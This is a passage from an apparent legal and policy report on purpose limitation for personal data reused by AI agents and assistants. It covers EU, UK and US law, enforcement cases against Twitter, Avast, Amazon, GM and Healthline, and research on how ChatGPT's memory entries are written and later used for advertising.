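A vague notice does not let the company use the data however it likes, either. In the Working Party's view, regulators should work out the real purpose from all the facts, including what people in that situation would commonly understand. The opinion is not binding, and it interpreted the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced in 2018. But the GDPR kept the directive's basic rule almost word for word, and Article 6(4) largely follows the opinion's list of factors.

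### Digi and the forgotten test database

The nearest precedent for an agent's debugging logs is the case of Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company. According to the legal publisher Lexxion, Digi had a technical problem in April 2018 and copied about a third of its customer data, covering some 322,000 people, into a separate test database. It fixed the problem but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the test database and told the company. Digi reported the breach, and the Hungarian regulator fined it about €270,000 for breaking purpose limitation and storage limitation, the rule that a controller may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires.

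Digi challenged the decision, and the Budapest High Court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether a company may lawfully copy lawfully collected data into a second database. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2022) treated the copying as further processing and applied the Article 6(4) factors. The Court said these factors reflect the need for a concrete and sufficiently close link between the two purposes, so that the later use stays within what customers legitimately expect. Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts. Errors in the customer database could damage the service promised in those contracts, so testing the database and correcting its errors had the required link to the original purpose.

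The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges, but its reasoning strongly favoured Digi on purpose limitation and went against it on storage limitation. According to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles*, a company may not keep a test copy for longer than it needs for the tests and corrections. Digi kept its copy for many months after it had stopped needing it.

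A provider or deployer can therefore argue with some confidence that looking at a trace to repair an agent is compatible with the original purpose of running it. The Digi judgment is less helpful on three points. The Court noted that nothing in the case file showed the copied data to be sensitive, but a cardiology referral plainly is. Digi made its copy after a particular fault had appeared, whereas engineers generally log agent runs in advance, in case something goes wrong. Logging of this kind also has no moment when the testing ends. A company that kept such logs for a month could perhaps justify that period by how long its engineers take to notice faults. One that kept them indefinitely would be close to Digi's position in 2019.

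The amount of data can still be a problem. A case note in the European Data Protection Law Review, *The CJEU Delves into Purpose and Storage Limitation in Digi* (2022), describes the Court as expecting "granular necessity", meaning that each part of the processing has to be necessary for the purpose. For example, an engineer repairing a date field rarely needs to see the patient's diagnosis.

### The United Kingdom's list

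The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions came into force in February 2026, restates the compatibility factors and adds a list of purposes that the law treats as compatible whatever the original purpose was. The list covers:

- disclosure to a body that asks for the data because it needs it for a public task;
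- archiving in the public interest;
- public security, emergencies, and preventing or investigating crime;
- protecting someone's life or safeguarding a vulnerable person;
- collecting tax, and meeting a legal obligation.

The use must be necessary for the listed purpose, but the controller does not have to weigh the five factors. If the controller originally relied on the person's consent, it can rely on most of the listed purposes only where it cannot reasonably be expected to ask for consent again. Ministers can add purposes to the list by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

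The list does not include fixing faults, improving products, advertising or staff appraisal, so a British deployer still has to weigh the factors for these purposes. The change matters more when someone outside the company wants the records. If British police asked the logistics firm for the cardiology trace, the firm could treat the disclosure as compatible without considering what the employee had expected. The same Act confirms that scientific research includes privately funded and commercial research, as long as it can reasonably be described as scientific.

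### California and the rest of the United States

California's privacy statute, the CCPA, requires that a business's use of personal information be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. The state's regulations, in force since 2023, make the consumer's reasonable expectations the measure of this. Those expectations depend on:

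- the consumer's relationship with the business;
- the kind and amount of information;
- how the business obtained it;
- how clearly the business disclosed the purpose;
- how obvious it was that other companies were involved.

A business needs consent for any use that falls outside these limits. The statute has covered employees as well as customers since 2023.

The regulations also give examples that are more useful for assessing agents than anything in the GDPR. The link is strong when a consumer asks for a service and the business uses information from it to repair errors that stop it from working. The link is weak when a cloud storage company uses stored files to develop an unrelated facial recognition service.

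The United States has no general federal rule on using data for a new purpose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a 1914 statute that, as later amended, bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A company deceives its customers if it promises to use an assistant's records only for the user's tasks and then uses them to sell advertising. The FTC has also taken the position since 2004 that a company needs the customer's agreement to apply a material change in its privacy policy to data it has already collected.

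An FTC deception case depends on what the company promised. A company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception, which gives companies a reason to write vague notices. Under the GDPR, a vague purpose counts against the company, at least in principle. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that involve no false promise, but it must then show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

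### The EU's pending amendments

At the start of December 2026 the GDPR's purpose test was the same as it had been in 2018. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but its amendments to the GDPR are still a proposal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The Council and the European Parliament can negotiate only after Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

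The most disputed clause would let a controller process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI, on the ground of legitimate interest. The controller would still have to balance its interest against the person's, and the person could still object (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The campaign group noyb sees little protection in these safeguards. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the clause "digital expropriation" and warns that large companies could use everything they have collected over decades for any project involving AI. The Brussels think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), considers the clause a gain because it would settle whether developers always need consent for large-scale training.

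As written, the clause concerns the legal ground and does not change the compatibility test. According to the preamble of a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), all the GDPR's other requirements and principles would continue to apply. A provider would therefore still have to show that training on old agent transcripts is compatible with the reason it kept them. Noyb's reading goes further than the text, but its worry about practice is reasonable. The draft's considerations for balancing interests, such as reasonable expectations and safeguards, are nearly the same as those in Article 6(4), so a company that decided it met one test would be unlikely to decide it failed the other.

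EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, argues that the amendments together weaken purpose limitation, because a company could describe its reuse of data as AI development or as scientific research. The research route matters more here because it would remove the compatibility test altogether, as a note from the Council of the EU's presidency confirms. Existing law already comes close to this, but neither the GDPR nor any other EU instrument has a binding definition of research in its operative provisions (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*).

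The June draft's definition of research requires independence, a systematic method, transparency and a contribution to general knowledge, but it lets private companies do the research and use the results commercially. A provider that studied transcripts of agents failing on booking sites and published its findings might well qualify, but one that trained a commercial model on the same transcripts and kept its method secret should not.

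The Council also wants a narrow exception for health data and other sensitive data that gets into training sets incidentally. Under the June draft, this exception would not cover sensitive data that people give an AI system while using it, such as the referral letter. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council declined to narrow the definition of personal data. Instead, Cornelißen writes, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for an outside recipient who cannot identify the person. An analytics company that received agent traces under code numbers might then not be bound by purpose limitation, although the time and place of a cardiology appointment can be enough to identify a patient.

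### Three reuses of the cardiology booking

Suppose the logistics firm is in the EU and has told its staff that it keeps the agent's records "to carry out the tasks you give the agent". The trace of the booking includes the referral letter, but a booking with a cardiologist is health data even without the letter.

| Factor | Fixing a fault | Choosing advertisements | Assessing the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
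| Link to the booking | Close, since a faulty agent cannot book | None | Weak |
| Context | Staff expect the firm to repair its tools | Nobody expects a work tool to sell their attention | The employer has power over her |
| Nature of the data | Health data, mostly irrelevant to the repair | Health data, which is what gives it value | Health data, absences, a confidential HR entry |
| Consequences | A colleague may read the diagnosis | Strangers may learn of or exploit her condition | Pay, promotion or dismissal |
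| Safeguards | Masking, few readers, early deletion | Removing the health data removes the point | Grouped figures are safer but cannot rate one person |
| Result | Compatible, with safeguards | Incompatible without her consent | Incompatible |

Suppose the agent had booked the appointment for Thursday, the one day she had ruled out. The engineer who investigates needs her request, the dates the clinic offered and the date the agent chose. This is close to *Digi*, so the firm can rely on that ruling. But the GDPR separately bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and a compatible purpose does not lift that ban. The firm's simplest solution is to remove the letter and the clinic's name before the engineer opens the trace, and to delete the copy once the agent handles dates correctly.

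The logistics firm has no advertising business, so the advertiser would be the provider or the clinic's booking vendor. Either would be a controller, because it would be acting for its own purposes. The Working Party wrote in 2013 that profiling people for behavioural advertising would almost always require their opt-in consent. For health data, the consent must be explicit. The employee must give it herself, and the firm cannot give it for her by accepting the provider's terms. If a consumer service instead announces from the start that it will choose advertisements based on what users ask it, advertising is one of the original purposes and there is no reuse to test. The company still needs a legal ground for the advertising and an exception that allows it to use the health data.

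Assessing the employee is a problem mainly because her employer would be doing it. She gave the agent her letter to get an appointment, and the firm would be using the result to judge her reliability or her working hours. Her consent would hardly help, because EU regulators consider that employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. The same reasoning applies to the telemetry table that a manager took to an appraisal, although that case is a little less extreme because the table held no health data.

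If the firm had announced in advance that it would use agent records in appraisals, the use would not have come as a surprise. The firm would still have had to show that it needed the records for this and comply with national employment law, which in some countries gives staff representatives a say. If the firm had evidence that someone was using the agent to copy customer lists to a private account, searching that person's traces for the copying would be much more closely linked to running the agent safely than using them in appraisals, but the evidence would not justify reading the cardiology letter.

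### What "improving the service" leaves open

These three answers are fairly clear because each reuse has a definite aim. But companies use the phrase "improving the service" for anything from correcting the Thursday booking to developing a health insurance product.

California's two examples are repairs and an unrelated product, and most of what AI companies want to do with traces falls between them. Suppose the provider collects thousands of failed bookings, from this firm and others, and trains its next model on them. One argument for compatibility is that the employee uses the agent regularly and will get better bookings as a result. The provider can also remove names, and failed tasks are probably among the most useful training data for making agents reliable. *Digi* offers some support, since the Court accepted that customers expect a company to correct errors that damage their service.

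However, Digi was correcting errors in a system that served the customers whose data it had copied. A new model serves everyone, and the employee may have left the firm before its release. The provider also cannot undo the use as easily as Digi, which could delete its test database. If the model has memorised part of the letter, removing the text may require retraining. The concrete link that *Digi* requires seems hard to show for this kind of training, though easier if the provider trains only on which buttons the agent clicked and in what order.

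In a 2023 ruling on Meta's combination of user data from several sources (C-252/21), the Court of Justice accepted that a company might have a legitimate interest in improving its product. It doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it. The ruling concerned the legal ground for processing, not compatibility, but users' reasonable expectations count in both.

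A provider can try to avoid the test by writing "to provide and improve our services" into its notice. Training is then supposedly part of the original purpose, so there is no new use to test, and a regulator who accepted this would have very little left to enforce. The Working Party considered this phrasing too vague, and a regulator who followed its 2013 opinion would also consider what users had actually understood.

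Companies would reduce the uncertainty by naming each activity separately. The logistics firm's provider could state that it keeps traces for 30 days to repair faults, counts failures by type without keeping the text, and trains only on transcripts from customers who have agreed. These statements are specific enough to check against what the provider does. The Spanish regulator's guidance on agents likewise favours separating agent memory by purpose.

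## How regulators have enforced purpose limits

Regulators have rarely had to decide so far whether a provider may train its next model on records of an agent's failed bookings. Most of their cases are simpler. A company collected data to run or protect a service, then found a profitable second use for it that usually contradicted what it had told customers. The largest cases are American and ended in settlements, so most of the facts come from government allegations that the companies did not have to admit.

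### Twitter's security phone numbers

In May 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts, for example so that it could send them login codes. According to the FTC, it also let advertisers match this information against their own lists, or lists bought from data brokers, to target ads at particular people. More than 140 million users gave Twitter a phone number or email address for security between 2014 and 2019.

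Even if Twitter's users had suspected that it was using their security phone numbers for advertising, they could not easily have refused, because they would have given up some security. The FTC's order later required Twitter to offer ways of confirming a login that need no phone number. An AI provider's monitoring log is similar to those phone numbers, because people accept it as a protection against misuse.

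In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle an FTC data probe. The FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022), but Twitter was already under a 2011 order that barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' information. The new order banned Twitter from profiting from the data and required it to tell users what it had done. The order's main terms did not require Twitter to delete the data, and Twitter still needed the phone numbers for security.

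Twitter had also claimed to comply with Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. The Justice Department, which filed the case, noted that Privacy Shield banned uses incompatible with the purposes users had authorised. Because Twitter had promised to follow this rule, American officials could enforce a version of the European principle.

### Avast's browsing histories

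Antivirus software has to see which web addresses a user opens in order to block the dangerous ones. Avast, which also promised to block tracking by other companies, stored its users' browsing data indefinitely and sold it through a subsidiary, Jumpshot, to more than 100 buyers, according to the FTC. Under a 2017 contract, the advertising group Omnicom paid about $2 million a year for an "All Clicks Feed" of every address that particular people clicked on while browsing. The Record reported that Omnicom could link the feed to data brokers' files on the same people and sell products made from it.

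Avast settled with the FTC in 2024 for $16.5 million, which the agency planned to use to compensate customers. The terms the FTC announced also required Avast to delete the data it had given Jumpshot and any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it. According to MediaPost, Avast disagreed with the FTC's account of the facts and stressed that it had voluntarily closed Jumpshot in 2020, four years before the settlement.

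The FTC had already used this remedy on working models in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete the face recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures. An AI provider that trained on agent transcripts without permission would lose much more from an order like that than from a fine of Avast's size.

### Alexa's recordings of children

When someone speaks to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, Amazon saves a recording and a written transcript. American law lets companies keep children's data only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for. According to KTTN's *Amazon to pay $25 million penalty for alleged violations of children's privacy*, the government alleged that Amazon had broken this rule since at least May 2018 by keeping children's recordings indefinitely by default. Mahoning Matters reported that more than 800,000 children under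 13 had Alexa profiles.

According to the FTC, the recordings also gave Amazon a valuable database for training Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Samuel Levine, who then ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that nothing could justify keeping such data indefinitely, least of all training algorithms.

Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over FTC claims that Alexa violated children's privacy. The court order requires Amazon to delete child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent asks to keep them, according to the Justice Department. Amazon must also delete certain recordings and location data, and it may not train algorithms on the data it has to delete, according to VentureBeat's *FTC fines Amazon $25M for violating children's privacy with Alexa*. The order did not cover the speech models that Amazon had already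 trained.

The Alexa case is the closest of these to one about an AI agent, but the government relied mainly on the retention rule and on Amazon's failure to honour deletion requests. It did not have to show that using a child's question for training was incompatible with answering it. A law specific to children's data made the case easier. No equivalent federal law protects an adult who sends an agent a referral letter.

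### General Motors and the insurers

General Motors (GM) runs OnStar, a subscription service for its cars that can summon an ambulance after a crash or give directions. From 2016 it also collected data through Smart Driver, a feature that showed customers how often they braked or accelerated hard. GM kept this data for years after the services stopped needing it. In 2020 it began selling the data to two brokers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, which wanted to rate drivers for car insurers. These facts come from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), according to which GM earned about $20 million nationwide from the sales.

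GM's own rules should have prevented it from selling customers' data. Its 2019 privacy policy barred staff from using information collected for one specific service in marketing without further notice or consent. The policy also called for risk assessments, but GM could not produce one for its decision to sell the data. GM also sent LexisNexis the places where customers had parked, which can reveal a visit to a clinic or a church, although LexisNexis did not use locations in its ratings. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending it location data.

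California argued that GM had broken the state's purpose limitation rule because rating drivers for insurers was unrelated to the services customers had signed up for, and GM had never disclosed it. The state also argued that disclosure would probably not have been enough, citing its regulations' example of the cloud storage company and the face recognition service. A company that sold agent traces to insurers could expect the same argument.

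GM has since settled with federal and state authorities. An FTC order made final in January 2026 bars GM for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, and requires it for 20 years to get customers' consent for most uses of data from their cars. The FTC announced no payment. California secured $12.75 million in May 2026. In October GM agreed to pay $220 million to a coalition of 36 attorneys general, according to *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026). That settlement covers data on nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*, so the payment comes to about $21 per driver. Texas is still pursuing its own suit over the data of more than 1.5 million Texans.

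Napa County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026), which put California's settlement into effect, gives GM 180 days to delete the driving data it had kept, unless a customer consents to GM keeping it. GM may also keep data that it needs to defend itself against legal claims or to improve and develop "products, services, or technology", provided that it excludes marketing and gives other companies only de-identified data. Although the judgment restricts reuse, the product development exception is nearly as open-ended as "improving the service".

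### Healthline's article titles

In July 2025 Healthline, an ad-funded website that publishes health articles, agreed to pay California $1.55 million. The state alleged that Healthline had shared data with advertisers even after readers opted out, including the titles of articles that suggested a reader had a particular disease. California argued that this broke the purpose limitation rule, because people who look up a diagnosis do not expect the website to share it with advertisers.

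*California's GM settlement* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, groups Healthline with earlier cases about notices and opt-outs, and allegations about those did make up much of the Healthline case. The case still matters for agents because the article titles alone were enough to reveal an illness. A list of the pages that the logistics firm's agent opened while looking for a cardiologist would reveal as much about the employee.

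California's settlement with Healthline bars the company from sharing article titles that suggest a diagnosis. The state did not announce any requirement that Healthline delete data or retrieve it from advertisers. California's purpose rule took effect in 2023, and the state acted within about two and a half years.

### European decisions

The GDPR bans incompatible reuse of personal data whether or not a company broke a promise. In one Belgian case, an architect had emailed a mayor about a planning matter on behalf of two residents, whose addresses were on the message. The day before the local elections in October 2018, the mayor replied to the email with campaign material. The Belgian data protection authority found that campaigning was incompatible with the reason the mayor had the addresses, and fined the mayor €2,000 in May 2019.

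In larger European cases, regulators have often ruled on the legal ground for using the data rather than on purpose compatibility. The Czech regulator fined Avast 351 million crowns, about €14 million, in 2024 for passing browsing data to Jumpshot without a valid ground. In January 2023 Ireland's regulator fined WhatsApp €5.5 million because it had treated its contract with users as a sufficient ground for using their data to improve the service. A regulator that finds no valid ground doesn't need to decide whether two purposes are compatible, which may be one reason so few large fines apply the compatibility test. The WhatsApp decision still matters for AI providers, because they cannot simply declare that training is part of their contract with users.

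### Chatbots

Regulators have begun to act on chatbots, but they have either penalised failings other than the reuse of data or only asked questions. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a legal ground for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice and did not check users' ages. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika, which is more relevant to reuse. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they run their companion chatbots and what they do with the personal information in conversations. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

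One reason for the lack of penalties may be that it is too early.

| Case | Reason for collecting the data | Later use | Time from reuse to penalty | Sum | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Account security | Targeted advertising | 9 years (2013 to 2022) | $150 million | None; ban on profiting from the data |
| Avast | Protection against dangerous sites | Sale of browsing histories | 10 years (2014 to 2024) | $16.5 million | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
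| Alexa | Answering requests | Training speech recognition | 5 years (2018 to 2023) | $25 million | Some of the data, but not trained models |
| GM | Emergency help, directions, driving tips | Driver ratings for insurers | 6 years (2020 to 2026) | $232.75 million from states | Stored data in California, with exceptions |
| Healthline | Showing articles | Targeted advertising | Unclear | $1.55 million | None announced |
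| Belgian mayor | A planning request | Election campaign | 7 months | €2,000 | None announced |

The four large American cases took seven and a half years on average. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. Even if OpenAI had begun an unlawful reuse that day, a regulator working at the same pace would not penalise it until 2030. The lack of such cases as of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that providers have kept to their purposes.

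### What brings a case to light

In 2023, California's privacy agency asked GM what it did with driving data. GM named emergency responders and other harmless recipients but left out its sales to LexisNexis and Verisk. On 11 March 2024, the New York Times reported that carmakers were passing driving data to insurers. After his premium jumped, one driver had asked LexisNexis for his file and received 258 pages listing 640 trips. GM halted the sales after the report, before state and federal authorities began the investigations that led to the settlements.

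Reporters exposed Avast's sale of users' browsing data in January 2020, and the company closed Jumpshot, the subsidiary that sold it, within days. Child advocacy groups complained to the FTC about Alexa in 2019, and in Belgium, people who had received a mayor's campaign emails complained.

Outsiders could find the data that left Avast and GM, but reuse inside a company, as at Twitter and Amazon, is harder to detect. Twitter itself disclosed the advertising use in October 2019 and called it inadvertent. Reuse of agent traces for model training would also be internal. An employee whose referral letter ended up in a training set would get no sign of it, such as an unexplained bill or a stray email, and would have no company like LexisNexis to ask for her file. Unless a member of staff speaks up, the regulator has to rely on the company's own answers, and GM's answer in 2023 was misleading.

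### Penalties and gains

Suppose a company cares only about money. If it earns *G* from a reuse and pays a penalty *F* when caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*, it will hold back when

*p* × *F* > *G*, or *p* > *G* / *F*

GM earned about $20 million from the sales and has agreed to pay the states $232.75 million. With a penalty that large, a chance of being caught above about 9% would have made the sales unprofitable on average. But GM decided in 2020, when it had no reason to expect a penalty of that size. Until GM settled, California's largest privacy penalty of this kind was the $2.75 million that Disney agreed to pay in February 2026, according to Kiowa County Press' *GM just paid a record penalty for breaking California privacy law*. With a $2.75 million penalty, the sales would have been profitable even if GM were certain to be caught.

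California's law would have allowed a far larger sum than GM agreed to pay the state. The state asked for $2,663 per violation, and GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians. Even 200,000 violations would come to more than $530 million, over 40 times the settlement. Settlements are usually lower than the maximum, and it also helped GM that Californian insurers could not lawfully use the ratings, so the ratings didn't raise anyone's premium there.

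Avast's $16.5 million penalty was probably smaller than Jumpshot's revenue. It equals about eight years of fees from Omnicom, one of Jumpshot's more than 100 buyers. Twitter paid about $1.07 for each affected user. Nobody has published how much Twitter earned from the matched phone numbers, so it's impossible to say whether the penalty exceeded the gain.

Delay makes a penalty cheaper. At an interest rate of 8%, a company can cover a dollar due in seven and a half years by setting aside 56 cents today.

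### What an order cannot undo

Orders bind the company that signed them, but that company has often already passed the data to others. California's judgment requires GM to ask its former buyers to delete the data, and GM may not sell them more until they confirm receiving the request, but they do not have to confirm that they have deleted anything. According to Smalley's report on the larger settlement, GM had earlier wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it was not monitoring them. When it found the mistake, it quietly removed them from Smart Driver but allegedly let the brokers and insurers keep the data it had already collected.

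GM's privacy notice for Californians flatly denied that it sold driving data, which made deception easy to allege. A vaguer notice would have given the FTC a weaker case. California argued that disclosure alone would not have made GM's conduct lawful. That argument would also apply to companies with vaguer notices, but no court has ruled on it. GM agreed to the judgment without a trial or any finding of fact, and a company that fights such a claim could still win.

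This kind of enforcement doesn't prevent reuse that the law permits. For example, Singapore's police were legally allowed to request TraceTogether data, so a regulator would have had no grounds for a fine.

### Companies that nobody sued

Regulators would reply that they don't need to catch every violator, because other companies' lawyers can learn where the limit is from an order against one company. The FTC publishes guidance on its cases for this reason. On this view, the GM settlement is valuable because it deters other carmakers from selling driver data.

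Some evidence suggests that companies adjust when they expect enforcement and return to their earlier practices when it does not come. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used, many of which receive visitors' data. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the websites' use of such suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%, before any regulator had fined any of them. By the end of the year it had returned to its earlier level. However, the study measured the effect of a new law, not of orders against particular firms.

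These cases suggest that earlier enforcement did little to deter later misuse. Twitter violated an order that already applied to it. GM kept selling driver data for almost two years after Twitter's penalty, even though the penalty had been national news and GM had a written policy against such sales. It stopped when a newspaper published the story, months before any authority sued it. Verisk's refusal to accept location data shows that some companies' lawyers are cautious in advance, but the complaint does not indicate that earlier cases were the reason.

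The DLA Piper analysis is a sign that lawyers notice these settlements and explain them to clients, but it doesn't show whether the clients then delete anything. Researchers could investigate this by comparing carmakers' data sales and retention periods before and after March 2024, or AI providers' terms before and after the next large penalty. To separate the effect of an order from the effect of bad publicity, they would need cases in which the order came before the publicity, unlike in the GM and Avast cases.

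## How conversation memory gets new uses

LexisNexis and Verisk had to process years of braking data before they could rate individual drivers. An AI assistant's memory needs far less processing, because it already consists of plain sentences about one person's health, plans and tastes. The company that runs the assistant can use those sentences to choose advertisements. The assistant can also use them in a task that the user never connected with the original conversation.

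### How an assistant writes a memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how ChatGPT saves memories about its users. The model can call a "bio" tool, much as an agent calls a calendar tool. When a message contains something that might be useful later, the model writes a sentence about the user and the tool stores it. Users can ask for this, for example by typing "remember that I'm vegetarian", but according to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may also save details "without you needing to ask".

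In a later conversation, the harness places the stored entries before the user's message. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses the template that ChatGPT used for this in September 2025. A single sentence in the template introduces all the entries both as "inferred from past conversations" and as factual knowledge about the user. The model therefore receives guesses and near-quotations under one heading.

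A memory usually has to be more general than the message it came from, because the details of one week are little help in the next, and generalising involves guessing. When the logistics employee asked for a morning appointment one week, the agent noted that she prefers mornings, but she may just have had several busy afternoons. The agent also noted that she sees a cardiologist, which would have been wrong if the referral letter had been her father's.

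Most entries, however, record what users said. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare real memory entries with each user's history. It classified 77% as things users had said, directly or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. Others assumed too much, as when one person typed "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana."

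The researchers also report a more reassuring figure: 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. But they measured this by shared words, so a guess that reuses the user's vocabulary, as the Nirvana entry does, can count as grounded. The text they compared against also included earlier memories, so one guess could help a later one count as grounded.

### What 80 people's memories contained

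In a study presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026, Dash and colleagues obtained ChatGPT users' memories through the GDPR, which gives people a right to a copy of their data. They used Prolific, a website for paid study participants, to recruit 80 ChatGPT users who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants requested their files from OpenAI and donated them to the researchers, who searched them for the bio tool's confirmation messages and traced each one back to the message that had triggered it. This produced 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

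Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a request. ChatGPT wrote the rest without being asked. The researchers detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", which misses other phrasings and may miss other languages, and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But the true share is unlikely to be much higher, because *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 4.64% of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates followed a user's command.

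GPT-4o also sorted the entries by the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of them and special-category data, such as health or religion, in 7%. Among people with any entries, 54% had at least one in a special category, and 35% had one about their health. These figures are estimates, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on only 74% of a sample. The 28% is probably too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, because every memory entry belongs to somebody's account.

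According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information, including health information, unless the user asks. The study's results seem inconsistent with that. About 143 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, but the researchers detected only 84 requests to remember something. Even if every request had concerned sensitive information, ChatGPT would have stored about 60 sensitive entries without being asked.

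Fifty-two percent of the entries contained a psychological observation, meaning one about the user's desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs or similar states. One entry recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times", and another that the user relied on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and a lack of money. The category is broad and also included an entry about someone who had not known what a Gantt chart was. Desires, defined to include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared most often, in 73% of the psychological entries.

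Dash and colleagues point out that advertising platforms have generally needed only broad interest categories, whereas an assistant needs information about what a particular person is trying to do. That makes the assistant's memory attractive for advertising, because a sentence about what someone wants predicts what they might buy better than a list of pages they have visited.

Deleting the entries would leave the information in the conversations. The same researchers trained freely available models on about 87 examples from five users, and the models learned to write memories fairly similar to ChatGPT's. Running this kind of extraction on all of a user's messages, including the many from which ChatGPT had stored nothing, would reveal even more sensitive information. A company that keeps the raw history can produce a new set of memories at any time.

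### What advertising uses

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, to adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Labelled ads appear below answers. The system chooses them based on the current conversation, general location and language, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier ads.

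OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in 2024 to make answers more useful, but by 2026 a memory saved in 2025 could also help to choose an advertisement. This new use is a doubtful case of function creep under Koops's definition, because OpenAI announced the change and lets users refuse it. But users can make an informed choice only if they know what the setting covers, and ChatGPT wrote almost all of these memories without being asked.

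Users can turn off all ad personalisation, or only the use of past chats and memory. They can also clear their ad history, which OpenAI then removes within 30 days. People on the Free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation. Temporary chats show no ads. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, and OpenAI says it never gives them chats, memories or names.

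OpenAI also promises not to place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. As written, the promise covers where ads appear but leaves open whether a stored entry about a heart complaint could influence which ad appears beside a conversation about recipes.

The programme has also grown since February, when advertisers were to receive only totals. In October, OpenAI announced more measurement tools and more partnerships for attribution, which means working out whether an ad led to a sale (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

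OpenAI has added ads to its European privacy policy, with a legal ground for each kind. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, explains that generic ads rest on OpenAI's legitimate interest and use the current chat, location, time of day and device type. Personalised ads rest on consent and also use earlier chats. Reports that ChatGPT doesn't use chat histories for advertising are therefore right only about generic ads. Advertisers and data partners can also tell OpenAI about a person's purchases.

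Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI, its assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to personalise the posts and ads they see on its platforms. Meta offered no way to opt out at launch, so people who objected had to stop talking to the assistant. It excluded some topics, including health, religion, sexual orientation and political views, and initially left out the EU, the UK and South Korea. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising.

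| Service | What can influence the ads | What the user can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go, outside Europe | Current chat, location, language; also past chats, memory and ad history if personalisation is on | Personalisation, or only past chats and memory; on Free, all ads, for lower limits |
| ChatGPT Free and Go, EU and Switzerland | Current chat, location, time of day, device; past chats only with consent, and not at launch | Consent, at any time |
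| ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu | No ads | Not applicable |
| Meta AI | Conversations with the assistant, except on listed sensitive topics | No switch for this use at launch |
| Claude | No ads | Not applicable |

### A German ruling and a warning

Snapchat, a messaging app for people aged 13 and over, has a chatbot called My AI. Before their first conversation with it, users had to tap "Okay" on a notice that Snap could use what they told the chatbot to improve its products and personalise their experience, including ads. Germany's federation of consumer organisations objected in October 2023 and later sued (Pfitzer, 2026, *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*).

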